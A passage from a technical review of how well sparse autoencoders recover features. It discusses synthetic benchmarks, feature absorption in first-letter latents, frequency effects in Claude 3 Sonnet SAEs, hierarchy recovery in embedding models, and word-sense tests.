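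The crowding makes the task hard for any simple encoder. A latent's detector that points exactly along its feature reads about 1 when the feature is on, but the other active features add interference, typically of nearly 0.5. About 3,180 features are off on a given input, and several dozen of their detectors will read above 1 by chance. An SAE that kept the 20 largest readings would pick more wrong features than right ones. TopK could therefore match nearly every direction and still have a poor F1, which the experiment did not measure.

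A more realistic version of the data has a long tail of rare features, with frequencies ranging from about 1 input in 16 to 1 in 316,000. On this data, TopK's recovery fell to 43%. The other three designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered between 7 and 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

These two percentages are compatible because an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nine tenths of the features. If it recovered exactly the most common 9%, each of these features would be on for at least 1 input in 40 or so, and together they would account for about 60% of all feature occurrences. With unequal frequencies, TopK recovered fewer than half as many features, but BatchTopK did better, probably because the most common features were now ten times as frequent as any had been before.

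It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* treats TopK's advantage as an artefact of the simplified data, because TopK did not stand out in the paper's comparisons with partly random SAEs on real activations. The failures may not carry over either, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is a high ratio. The same ratio would mean about 460 active features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 dimensions, and nobody knows how many are active there.

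### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Concepts in language come in families and related topics appear together, so independent features imitate it poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include this structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time, and each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Feature frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. This distribution is too flat for Peng and colleagues' analysis to guarantee the recovery of any feature when latents are scarce.

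The benchmark gives each feature a random score on every input and turns the feature on when its score passes a threshold. The scores share a small number of factors, so some features tend to turn on together. The benchmark also arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees, where each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be on only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be on together, just as a golden retriever is always a dog and never a poodle. A child activates more strongly when its parent does.

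Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. The best was the Matryoshka SAE, whose latents reached an average F1 of about 0.88, well short of perfect detection. Probes they trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, but the SAEs don't fully capture it. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero, whereas each probe had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1. The probes and latents also cover somewhat different features, because the benchmark scores each latent against the feature nearest to it. But vague labels can't explain any of the gap, because every feature here is perfectly defined. So when an SAE falls somewhat short of a probe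 on a loosely defined concept in a real model, the loose definition isn't necessarily the cause.

The benchmark also lets researchers change one property of the data at a time. To vary superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and four of the five SAE designs explained less of the variance. The fifth, the Matching Pursuit SAE, chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained more of the variance as overlap increased, but its MCC and F1 fell. With so much overlap, its flexible encoder could find combinations of latents that added up to the right activation without corresponding to the features that produced it.

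Stronger correlations between features had a milder effect. SAEs generally explained more of the variance and had slightly lower F1, while MCC showed no clear trend. This fits the account in the last section, in which an SAE lowers its error by mixing features that occur together. The effect may be small because the correlations are weak. In the benchmark, the scores of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, and a safeguard keeps this to around 0.08 even at the strongest setting. Real concepts are often much more strongly correlated, so the test is weak evidence that co-occurrence is harmless in language models.

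The family trees create much stronger dependence than the random correlations do, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the trees and the crowding mask the effect of those correlations. They also tried deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The Matryoshka SAE still had the best MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction. The ranking of designs therefore doesn't depend much on the shape of the trees, but this test doesn't isolate how much hierarchy worsens any one design's results.

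The ranking of SAE designs is less robust to the choice of measure and training setup. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested its four designs on SynthSAEBench, the Matryoshka SAE came last. With 20 active latents, its average best cosine similarity was 0.31, against 0.64 for TopK, a design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included. Unlike MCC, this average doesn't require one-to-one matches between latents and features, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's.

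### The number of active latents

In the experiment with 3,200 features, the researchers could set L0 to the true number of active features. With real activations they would have had to guess, and a wrong guess can be expensive. Bal varied *k* in TopK SAEs for the toy model described earlier, which has 22 well-represented features in 8 dimensions:

| Active latents (*k*) | Reconstruction loss | Recovery precision |
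|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

At *k* = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features in every run. At *k* = 13, the reconstruction loss was about 34 times lower but the SAE recovered few of the features, so choosing *k* by reconstruction loss alone would have selected the SAE with the worst recovery in the table.

This is partly because eight independent directions are enough to describe any point in an eight-dimensional space. An SAE that can use eight latents at a time can therefore, in principle, rebuild every activation from directions unrelated to the features, and sparsity no longer favours the true ones. SAEs trained on language models are unlikely to reach this point, because they use far fewer latents at a time than the model has dimensions. But Peng and colleagues' identifiability result suggests that the problem can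 start with fewer active latents, since the result no longer rules out a wrong set of directions once the SAE may use twice as many latents as there are active features.

Chen and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the experiment with 128 features mentioned earlier, where the number of active features varied between inputs and TopK's recovery collapsed between *k* = 20 and *k* = 50. Their own method, which tunes groups of latents to different firing rates, was no more robust to bad settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that it recovered all 128 features when the target rates covered the features' true frequencies, and only 5 when they didn't.

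In an easier experiment, with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions and exactly three drawn for each input, both methods recovered nearly all the features. The SAE had 16,384 latents, four per feature. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test of alignment than a fixed threshold. They measured the angle between the two closest true features and required a latent to be within a third of that angle from its matching feature, so no latent could match two features. If the closest pair were 60 degrees apart, the limit would be 20 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.94.

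More active latents don't always hurt recovery. In the SynthSAEBench runs from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raising the number of active latents (*k*) from 20 to 100 improved the average best cosine similarity for all four SAE designs, including from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. An average input in that benchmark has 34 active features, so a limit of 20 forces the SAE to leave some out or combine several in one latent. It would be easy to mistake the harm from too few or too many active latents for a property of the features themselves.

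The data can also be too dense for any setting to work well. Cui and colleagues predicted this with a theorem and confirmed it on 20 artificial features, though a modified SAE with a reweighted loss came closer to the true feature values when the features were less sparse.

### Common and rare features side by side

Most of these experiments change the whole dataset or the SAE. Chen and colleagues also ran two that come closer to a test of clarity, because each puts two kinds of feature in the same data and changes one property of one kind. They used 384 features in 100 dimensions, divided into two equal groups.

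In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used two groups of features that differed only in frequency. Some inputs drew three features from the common group alone, and the rest drew from both groups. Changing the share of each type of input controlled how rare the second group was. When all latents had the same target firing rate, recovery dropped sharply once the rare features occurred less than about 0.3 times as often as the common ones. When the latents were split into four groups with different target rates, the SAE still learned a fair portion of the rare features when they occurred less than a tenth as often as the common ones.

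In the other experiment, every feature had about the same average strength, but in one group the strength varied between inputs, so those features were sometimes much stronger than usual. The SAEs learned that group more reliably, and tuning groups of latents to different rates gave no evident advantage. A few strong examples seem to help an SAE find a direction that it would miss if the feature were always moderate.

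Frequency and strength therefore affect recovery even when the definitions are equally sharp. A comparison of clear and vague concepts in a language model would have to match them on both, because a clear concept might produce strong activations more often than an equally frequent vague one.

### Perfect clarity without reliable recovery

Every feature in these datasets is perfectly defined, yet the share that SAEs recovered from the same dataset ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, depending on the SAE's design. A clear definition is therefore not sufficient for recovery. This conclusion holds even if the data don't closely resemble a language model, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that clearly defined features are always recovered.

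These tests neither support nor refute the weaker claim that SAEs are more likely to recover clear features than unclear ones. Every feature in the data is perfectly defined, so clarity cannot explain any of the differences in recovery, and there are no ambiguous features for comparison. An SAE that recovers 9% of perfectly defined features might recover the same share of vague ones or none of them.

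Faint features are the closest thing to vague ones in these experiments. More variation in strength improved the match in direction but made features harder to detect. A vague concept that a model stores as a matter of degree might likewise have a good cosine similarity and a poor F1. However, the record of the random draws shows whether each faint feature is on, while nothing settles whether a borderline case counts as "tall". The drop in F1 may also be partly an artefact. With the widest spread that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, the recipe gives about a third of the appearances a strength of exactly zero. If the benchmark still counts these as appearances, no detector could find them.

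A researcher building an ambiguous artificial feature would first have to decide how ambiguity appears in an activation. The feature might never be fully off, its direction might shift with the context, or it might occur mostly alongside a neighbouring feature. Each choice would make recovery harder for a different reason, and the result would apply to language models only if they store vague concepts in that way. The SynthSAEBench paper acknowledges a similar limit in its benchmark, which models no complex geometry beyond overlapping directions and may omit phenomena that nobody has thought to include. Data with overlapping concepts can test part of the question, but only real activations can show how a model represents a vague concept.

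## Tests with precisely defined concepts in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can choose concepts defined by a rule or a list. A short program can check whether a character belongs to the Arabic script or whether a word begins with S, and a gazetteer gives the country of every city. These definitions leave annotators nothing to disagree about, so vagueness can't explain a poor match between a latent and such a concept. Another possible reason is that the model doesn't represent the concept, which a probe can help to check.

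In these tests, SAEs often have a latent that clearly corresponds to the concept, but it usually fails to activate on some examples of the concept. Many rare concepts have no latent.

### Scripts, DNA and base64

The earliest detailed results come from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023. They examined four latents from an SAE with 4,096. The latents respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a format that writes computer data as a string of letters, digits and the symbols + and /. For each context they wrote a program that gives a piece of text $s$ the score

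$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)} .$$

The score is above zero when the text is more likely in that context than in the training data as a whole. The program for DNA, for example, treats the context as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G.

Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, yet such tokens make up 81% of those on which the Arabic latent fires. The share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. The latent therefore detects Arabic script with good precision, but its recall is weaker. In a random sample of texts, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent fired in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into several tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the last of them, while a different latent fires on the first.

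To check that the latents weren't accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the most similar latent in its SAE:

| Context | Correlation of the latent with the program | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
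| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low partly because the program also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. The DNA program makes the opposite error and rejects a real sequence if there is a space between two triplets. In a sample of texts, the DNA latent was right in all but two of the cases where it and the program disagreed. Even a precisely defined concept can be hard to label from a fragment of text. For example, the token "fr" occurs both in base64 strings and as an abbreviation for French, and the two uses can't be told apart from the token alone.

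No single neuron isolates these concepts nearly as well as the SAE latents do. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that most activate each neuron and found Arabic text for only one neuron, in a single example. The neuron whose activity best tracks the Arabic latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The highest correlation between any neuron and the latent was only 0.18 for base64 and 0.1 for Hebrew. These results compare latents with neurons, so they don't show whether SAEs recover clear concepts more easily than vague ones.

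Bricken and colleagues say they picked the four latents for being easy to analyse. They expected it to be difficult to write a simple program for most of the others, such as one for text about fantasy games. Because they started from latents that the SAE had already learned, the selection problem applies. The results show that an SAE can recover a clear concept, but not that it recovers a vaguer one, such as fantasy games, any less well. All four latents correlated more strongly with their counterparts in the second model than the median latent did (0.72), but four hand-picked examples are too few to attribute this to the clarity of the concepts.

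A clear latent may also reflect the text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The SAE still contained many latents that respond to one token, such as "span" or "nature". Few concepts are clearer than token identity, and an SAE can find it in a network whose weights have no learned structure. There is better evidence that the model uses the Arabic latent, since removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

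The base64 results also changed with the size of the dictionary. An SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activate it and found ordinary text. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. The best single latent for base64 as a whole therefore loses recall as the SAE grows, even though the concept is as well defined as before. The narrower concepts are just as clear as the general one, so splitting doesn't necessarily move an SAE towards clearer or vaguer concepts.

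### Boroughs, elements and animals

Starting from a list of concepts and searching for their latents avoids the selection problem. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle of the model.

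For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activate it. A person then judged whether any description identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

London boroughs are very clearly defined, since each is a legal area with a published boundary. Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE.

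The standard for a match was generous, which makes the missing 40% more striking. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely have qualified as a latent for Feynman, but it would have counted, although it must also fire on other physicists. The researchers didn't measure how many mentions of a borough activate its latent, and they report that this was hard to measure at scale. A test that required a high F1 would probably have found fewer matches. The SAE may still represent a borough that has no latent of its own through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues note, for example, that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York state would together identify New York City.

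They then tested which concepts have a latent, using 100 to 200 items from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose items named by a single word with few other meanings. The test is unusually useful here because the concepts are almost equally clear but vary widely in frequency.

Elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had a latent, and elements that appeared rarely did not. In every category, the chance of finding a latent rose with the concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve, and the frequency needed was similar across categories. An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents in the SAE (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

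Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead. The smallest SAE had about 1 million live latents, the middle one about 2.7 million and the largest about 12 million. As a result, making the dictionary 32 times larger lowered the threshold only by a factor of about 12, from roughly one mention per million tokens to one per 12 million. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

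This is strong evidence that an SAE can miss a clear concept because it is rare. It agrees with the recovery principle that the most common features are recovered first, although the mathematics doesn't fully explain it. Templeton and colleagues tentatively connect the curve with Zipf's law, which says that the $n$-th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. The theorem gives no guarantee for a distribution that flat.

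The cause of the frequency effect is less certain than the pattern. Sonnet and its SAEs were trained on similar mixtures of text, so an element rarely mentioned in one set of training data was also rare in the other. Sonnet may represent such an element weakly, which would leave less for the SAEs to recover. The frequency counts also come from searching for each word, so the count for "lead" includes sentences unrelated to the metal. Since every concept tested was clearly defined, the experiment can't show whether SAEs would recover vague concepts of the same frequency less well.

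### Words that begin with S

Identifying a word's first letter is an even stricter test, because a rule decides every case and there are many examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested all 26 letters on Gemma-2-2B. It used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models.

The researchers showed the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activation on the next word it was asked about. They trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. In each SAE, they then took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One or two latents stood out for every letter, so the SAEs had clearly learned something about spelling.

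No SAE matched the probes' F1. The probes and latents were scored against the same labels, which have no borderline cases, and the probes' success shows that the activations contained the information in a simple form. The shortfall must therefore come from how the SAE divides that information among its latents. The kind of mistake depended on L0, the number of active latents. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 varied by letter.

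One SAE from an early layer has a latent for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. A latent for "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT", fires instead. Anyone who read only the texts that activate the first latent would miss this exception and take it for a simple detector of the letter.

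Chanin and colleagues found the missing information in the "short" latent. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on this word, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the main latent normally would.

They then removed the "short" latent, and the model's preference for S over the other letters dropped sharply. When they took the S component out of the latent's direction beforehand, removing the latent no longer had much effect. The model was therefore relying on the part of this latent that carries the first letter. This is an example of absorption, in which the "short" latent carries the first-letter information in place of the general one.

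Absorption is more troublesome than ordinary splitting. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a split into two latents with simple rules, one for words that start with a lower-case "l" and one for words that start with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both detects the letter much better than either alone. Absorption, by contrast, leaves exceptions that nobody could guess from the rule, and a researcher who reads only the texts on which a latent fires is unlikely to notice the words it missed.

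### How absorption lowers the loss

The standard SAE loss penalizes active latents, and absorption lowers this penalty without reducing reconstruction accuracy. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be perpendicular unit vectors giving the directions for "starts with S" and "short". The activation for "sun" contains $a_p$, and the activation for "short" contains $a_p + a_c$, because "short" also starts with S.

An SAE that recovered both features correctly would fire two latents on "short". Two changes let the SAE use only one. The decoder direction of the "short" latent becomes $a_c + a_p$, so this latent alone can reconstruct the activation. The encoder direction of the S latent becomes $a_p - a_c$. Its dot product with the activation is still 1 on "sun", but on "short" it is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the S latent doesn't fire.

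Training can get there gradually. Suppose the encoder direction of the S latent is $a_p - \delta a_c$ and the decoder direction of the "short" latent is $a_c + \delta a_p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the S latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the "short" latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,a_p + (a_c + \delta a_p) = a_p + a_c ,$$

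which is correct for any $\delta$. If $q$ is the share of inputs with both features and $r$ the share with only the general one, the average sum of the two latents' values is

$$q(2 - \delta) + r .$$

Every increase in $\delta$ lowers this sum and keeps the reconstruction perfect, so more absorption always lowers the loss. If the general feature is on for 25% of inputs and the specific one for 5%, then $q$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.20, and full absorption cuts the sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

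The calculation overstates the advantage of absorption for SAEs that multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, as those of Templeton and colleagues do. The direction $a_c + a_p$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the absorbed version of "short" has a penalty of about 1.41 instead of 1, while two separate latents would have a total penalty of 2. Absorption still reduces the penalty, but by about 0.59 instead of 1.

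Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four artificial features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, though still in 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on part of feature 0's direction. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

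This small experiment isolates the effect of co-occurrence better than any comparison in a language model could. Feature 0 kept its definition, direction, strength and frequency, and only its relation to another feature changed. Its latent now fires on only 80% of the feature's occurrences, which gives an F1 of about 0.89, although the latent's decoder direction is still exactly right. Feature 1's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its decoder direction is an equal mixture of the two features' directions and has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one. A researcher who measured only directions would conclude that feature 0 was recovered and feature 1 was not, while one who measured only firing would rate feature 1 as better recovered.

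Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of feature 0 vary, its latent still fired weakly alongside feature 1 and stopped firing only when feature 0 was weak. In another test, 5% of feature 1's appearances were without feature 0. The latent for feature 0 then had a value of 0.67 when both features were active, compared with 1 when only feature 0 was active. So a milder form of absorption can occur when two concepts often appear together, even if one doesn't strictly imply the other.

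To count cases in real models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it.

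The true rate of absorption is probably higher than the measured rate, which does not count partial absorption or cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token, and changing the original word has little effect.

First letters may be an extreme case. Every word determines its first letter, so any latent for a particular word could absorb the letter's latent. The precise definition guarantees this overlap between word and letter, as it does with golden retrievers and dogs. If common words are the most likely to have their own latents, as the results on elements and cities suggest, a general latent may first stop firing on some of its most familiar examples.

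### Prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues tested in 2026 whether general concepts return when SAEs become large enough. They used two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and nine dictionary sizes for each, from 512 to 131,072 latents. The labels came from three hierarchies:

| Inputs | General categories | Specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| The 200,000 most common English words | 26 first letters | 216 two-letter prefixes |
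| 69,182 cities | 6 continents | 87 countries |
| Scientific and common names of 123,495 species | 4 kingdoms | 495 categories in five ranks, from phylum to genus |

For each category, the researchers used half of the data to choose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1, then measured F1 on the other half. Choosing a threshold favors the SAE more than counting every firing does, because it can exclude weak false positives.

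Average F1 generally rose with dictionary size. At every level of all three hierarchies, it was highest in one of the two largest SAEs, which had 65,536 and 131,072 latents. The number of parent-child pairs in which both categories had a good latent also increased. So on average, the larger SAEs gained specific concepts without losing the general ones.

A clearly defined concept isn't always a fair test of an SAE. Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is Lima in" rather than bare city names, because no SAE of any size could reliably detect the continent from the names alone. Each city's continent is clearly defined, but an embedding of the city's name may represent it only weakly. If the researchers had used only the names, they might have attributed the failure to the SAEs when the feature was hardly active.

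Some general concepts did get worse before they got better. The letter "a" is the clearest example. At each size, Peng and colleagues took the best latent for words that begin with "a" and measured the share of words it caught within four groups:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah-" words | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
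| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" words had separate latents, and each also contained some of the direction for "a", as in the case of "short". The latent for "a" kept firing on "ah-" words, which had no latent of their own. In the largest SAE, with 131,072 latents, the specific latents no longer contained the direction for "a", and the latent for "a" fired on nearly the whole family again. This SAE did about as well on these four groups as the one with 512 latents.

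These SAEs differed in both dictionary size and the number of latents they could use per input, which was 32 for the smaller ones and 128 for the two largest. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller SAEs that could also use 128, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. This fits the explanation that absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. However, the comparison covers only five dictionary sizes, which don't include 2,048, where the latent for "a" did so badly.

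Allowing more active latents also has drawbacks. In Gemma-2-2B, the letter latents became less precise as L0 rose. In the Gemini SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions had a close match in every larger SAE when the limit was 32 active latents, but only 58.7% did when the limit was 128. The setting that restores one general concept may therefore make other latents less stable.

### Whether larger dictionaries undo absorption

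The two sets of results on first letters seem to conflict. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and concluded that changing size or sparsity wouldn't solve the problem, but Peng and colleagues found the best recovery in their widest SAEs and recommended training larger ones with suitable sparsity.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Chanin and colleagues looked for individual words that a letter's latent misses. Peng and colleagues averaged F1 over many words, and a latent can have a high average even if it misses a few of them. Even in their largest SAE, the latent for "a" missed about 5% of the "ab-" words. The averages don't show whether those misses were scattered errors or common words with latents of their own.

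The models also differ in what they represent. Each embedding in the prefix test represented a single word, whereas an activation in Gemma-2-2B also has to help predict what comes next. The largest Gemma Scope SAEs in the absorption study had about 65,000 latents, half as many as the largest SAEs for the embedding models, so nobody has yet tested whether the missing words return at the size that gave the best embedding results.

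The mathematical results are compatible, because they assume different things about how strongly features fire. If the general feature has strength $z_p$ and the specific one $z_c$, full absorption rewrites their sum as

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p - z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c + a_p) .$$

Because a latent can't have a negative value, absorption allows exact reconstruction only if the general feature is always at least as strong as the specific one. The proof that absorption lowers the loss assumes that both features have a strength of 1, so the general latent's value is exactly zero. Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies allows the specific feature to be stronger. Absorption would then cause reconstruction errors, so an SAE with a low enough loss must keep a latent that fires for the general feature. It is an empirical question which assumption better fits "starts with S" and "short".

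Peng and colleagues also searched for hierarchies without labels in their largest Gemini SAE. They looked for pairs of latents in which the broader one fires on at least 70% of the inputs that activate the narrower one, after a correction for small samples, and the narrower one fires on at most half of the inputs that activate the broader one. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane.

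These pairs show that general latents in a large SAE often keep firing alongside specific ones. But they can't establish how common absorption is, because the search finds only pairs in which the general latent fires most of the time. If the food latent never fired on texts about potatoes, the search would miss that pair. The 70% rule also allows many exceptions within the pairs it accepts.

The same reasoning may apply to Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found that the latents nearest to their Golden Gate Bridge latent include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that these latents point in similar directions because each has absorbed part of a shared feature for the region, and that the penalty on active latents was too strong. They haven't tested this on Sonnet. In their own Gemini SAEs, the latents for different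 prefixes beginning with "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072, as expected if the larger SAE had separated the shared part. But the larger SAE could also use twice as many latents per input, so it is again unclear how much of the improvement came from size.

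## Tests with ambiguous words and loosely defined concepts

SAEs do poorly on many loosely defined targets, such as the sense of a word, the emotion in a sentence or the intent behind a request, but no study has isolated the unclear definition as the cause. Low scores on these targets are harder to interpret than a latent's failure to detect a word that begins with S, which is a clearly defined target. They may come from the labels or the model instead of the SAE, and several of the best-known tests don't include a probe that would help to distinguish these causes.

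### One word with two meanings

Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half its meaning differs. For each sentence, they ran the SAE on the model's activation at the shared word and recorded which latent had the largest value. A pair is scored as correct if both sentences have the same top latent when the word's meaning is the same, or different top latents when it differs.

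Their main score is F1, with "same" as the positive answer. This has an awkward consequence. An SAE with the same top latent for every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67 without telling any senses apart. It is more informative to compare how often the top latent stays the same in each half of the data, which one can work out from the published scores:

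| SAE | F1 | Same top latent, same meaning | Same top latent, different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GPT-2 | 0.76 | 90% | 47% |
| JumpReLU, GPT-2 | 0.67 | over 99% | over 99% |
| TopK (*k* = 384), GPT-2 | 0.66 | 62% | 27% |
| Public SAE for GPT-2 | 0.73 | 94% | 62% |
| Public SAE for Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 72% | 68% |
| Public SAE for Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 74% | 70% |

Minegishi and colleagues rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. Their table supports putting ReLU first, but not putting JumpReLU above TopK. The top latent in the TopK SAE often changed when the word's meaning changed, while the top latent in the JumpReLU SAE hardly ever changed. In the public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the top latent was almost as likely to stay the same when the meaning changed as when it didn't.

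This doesn't prove that the Gemma SAE has no latents for word senses. A latent for the word "space" could be the strongest in both sentences while weaker latents for outer space and for gaps are also active. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than meaning. They also didn't train a probe on the sense labels, so we don't know whether the model's activations distinguished the senses at the layers they tested.

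In GPT-2, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents began to rise around the sixth of 12 layers, and reconstruction became worse over the same layers. The model has had more layers to process the context by then, so the improvement may come from the model rather than the SAE. Some of it could also be noise, because an SAE that picked its top latent at random would produce different top latents for nearly every different-meaning pair.

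Better reconstruction came with better separation in one comparison but not in another. At the fourth layer, accuracy rose from 0.60 with 8 latents per dimension to 0.67 with 64 (chance is 0.50), and reconstruction generally improved too. But JumpReLU and TopK, which were designed to reconstruct activations better at a given L0, didn't beat plain ReLU. That ranking may not hold for SAEs of ordinary sparsity, because the ReLU SAE had an unusually high L0 of 531 in a model with 768 dimensions, and JumpReLU's was above 700. With that many active latents, sparsity does little to steer an SAE toward the true directions, as in Bal's toy model.

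Some of the errors may come from the labels. In the test, an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth count as one meaning, but "saving" time and "saving" old photographs count as two. Another dictionary might divide these meanings differently.

The test can also count a pair as a success when the latents don't represent the word's senses. Minegishi and colleagues listed the tokens that each top latent's direction makes more likely. For "space", the lists fit the senses fairly well, with "flight" and "gravity" for one and "layout" and "vacated" for the other. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list includes "oons", "istics" and "park", which look like the endings of "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The pair counts as a success because this latent differs from the one for a ball that rolls into a pocket, but there is little sign that it represents dances.

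Clearly defined senses of a word can share one latent, like the meanings of "transform" in an earlier section. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 9B in which one latent covers both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another covers both a sudden flash and the Adobe Flash software. A second SAE, trained with an added penalty on latents that can be broken down into others, had separate latents for each sense. Only the training had changed, since the two kinds of cookie were just as easy to tell apart in both cases. The Adobe Flash latent fires rarely, yet it had the highest automated interpretation score in the paper's analysis of Gemma. These chosen examples don't show how often the penalty helps.

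### Emotions, topics and parts of speech

Looking only at the strongest latent discards most of what an SAE computes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* instead measures how differently every latent responds to the classes in a labelled dataset. Suppose there are $k$ classes, $f_i$ is the distribution of a latent's values on class $i$, and $M$ is the average of these distributions. The latent's score is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance,

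$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}} ,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if the latent's values have the same distribution for every class, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

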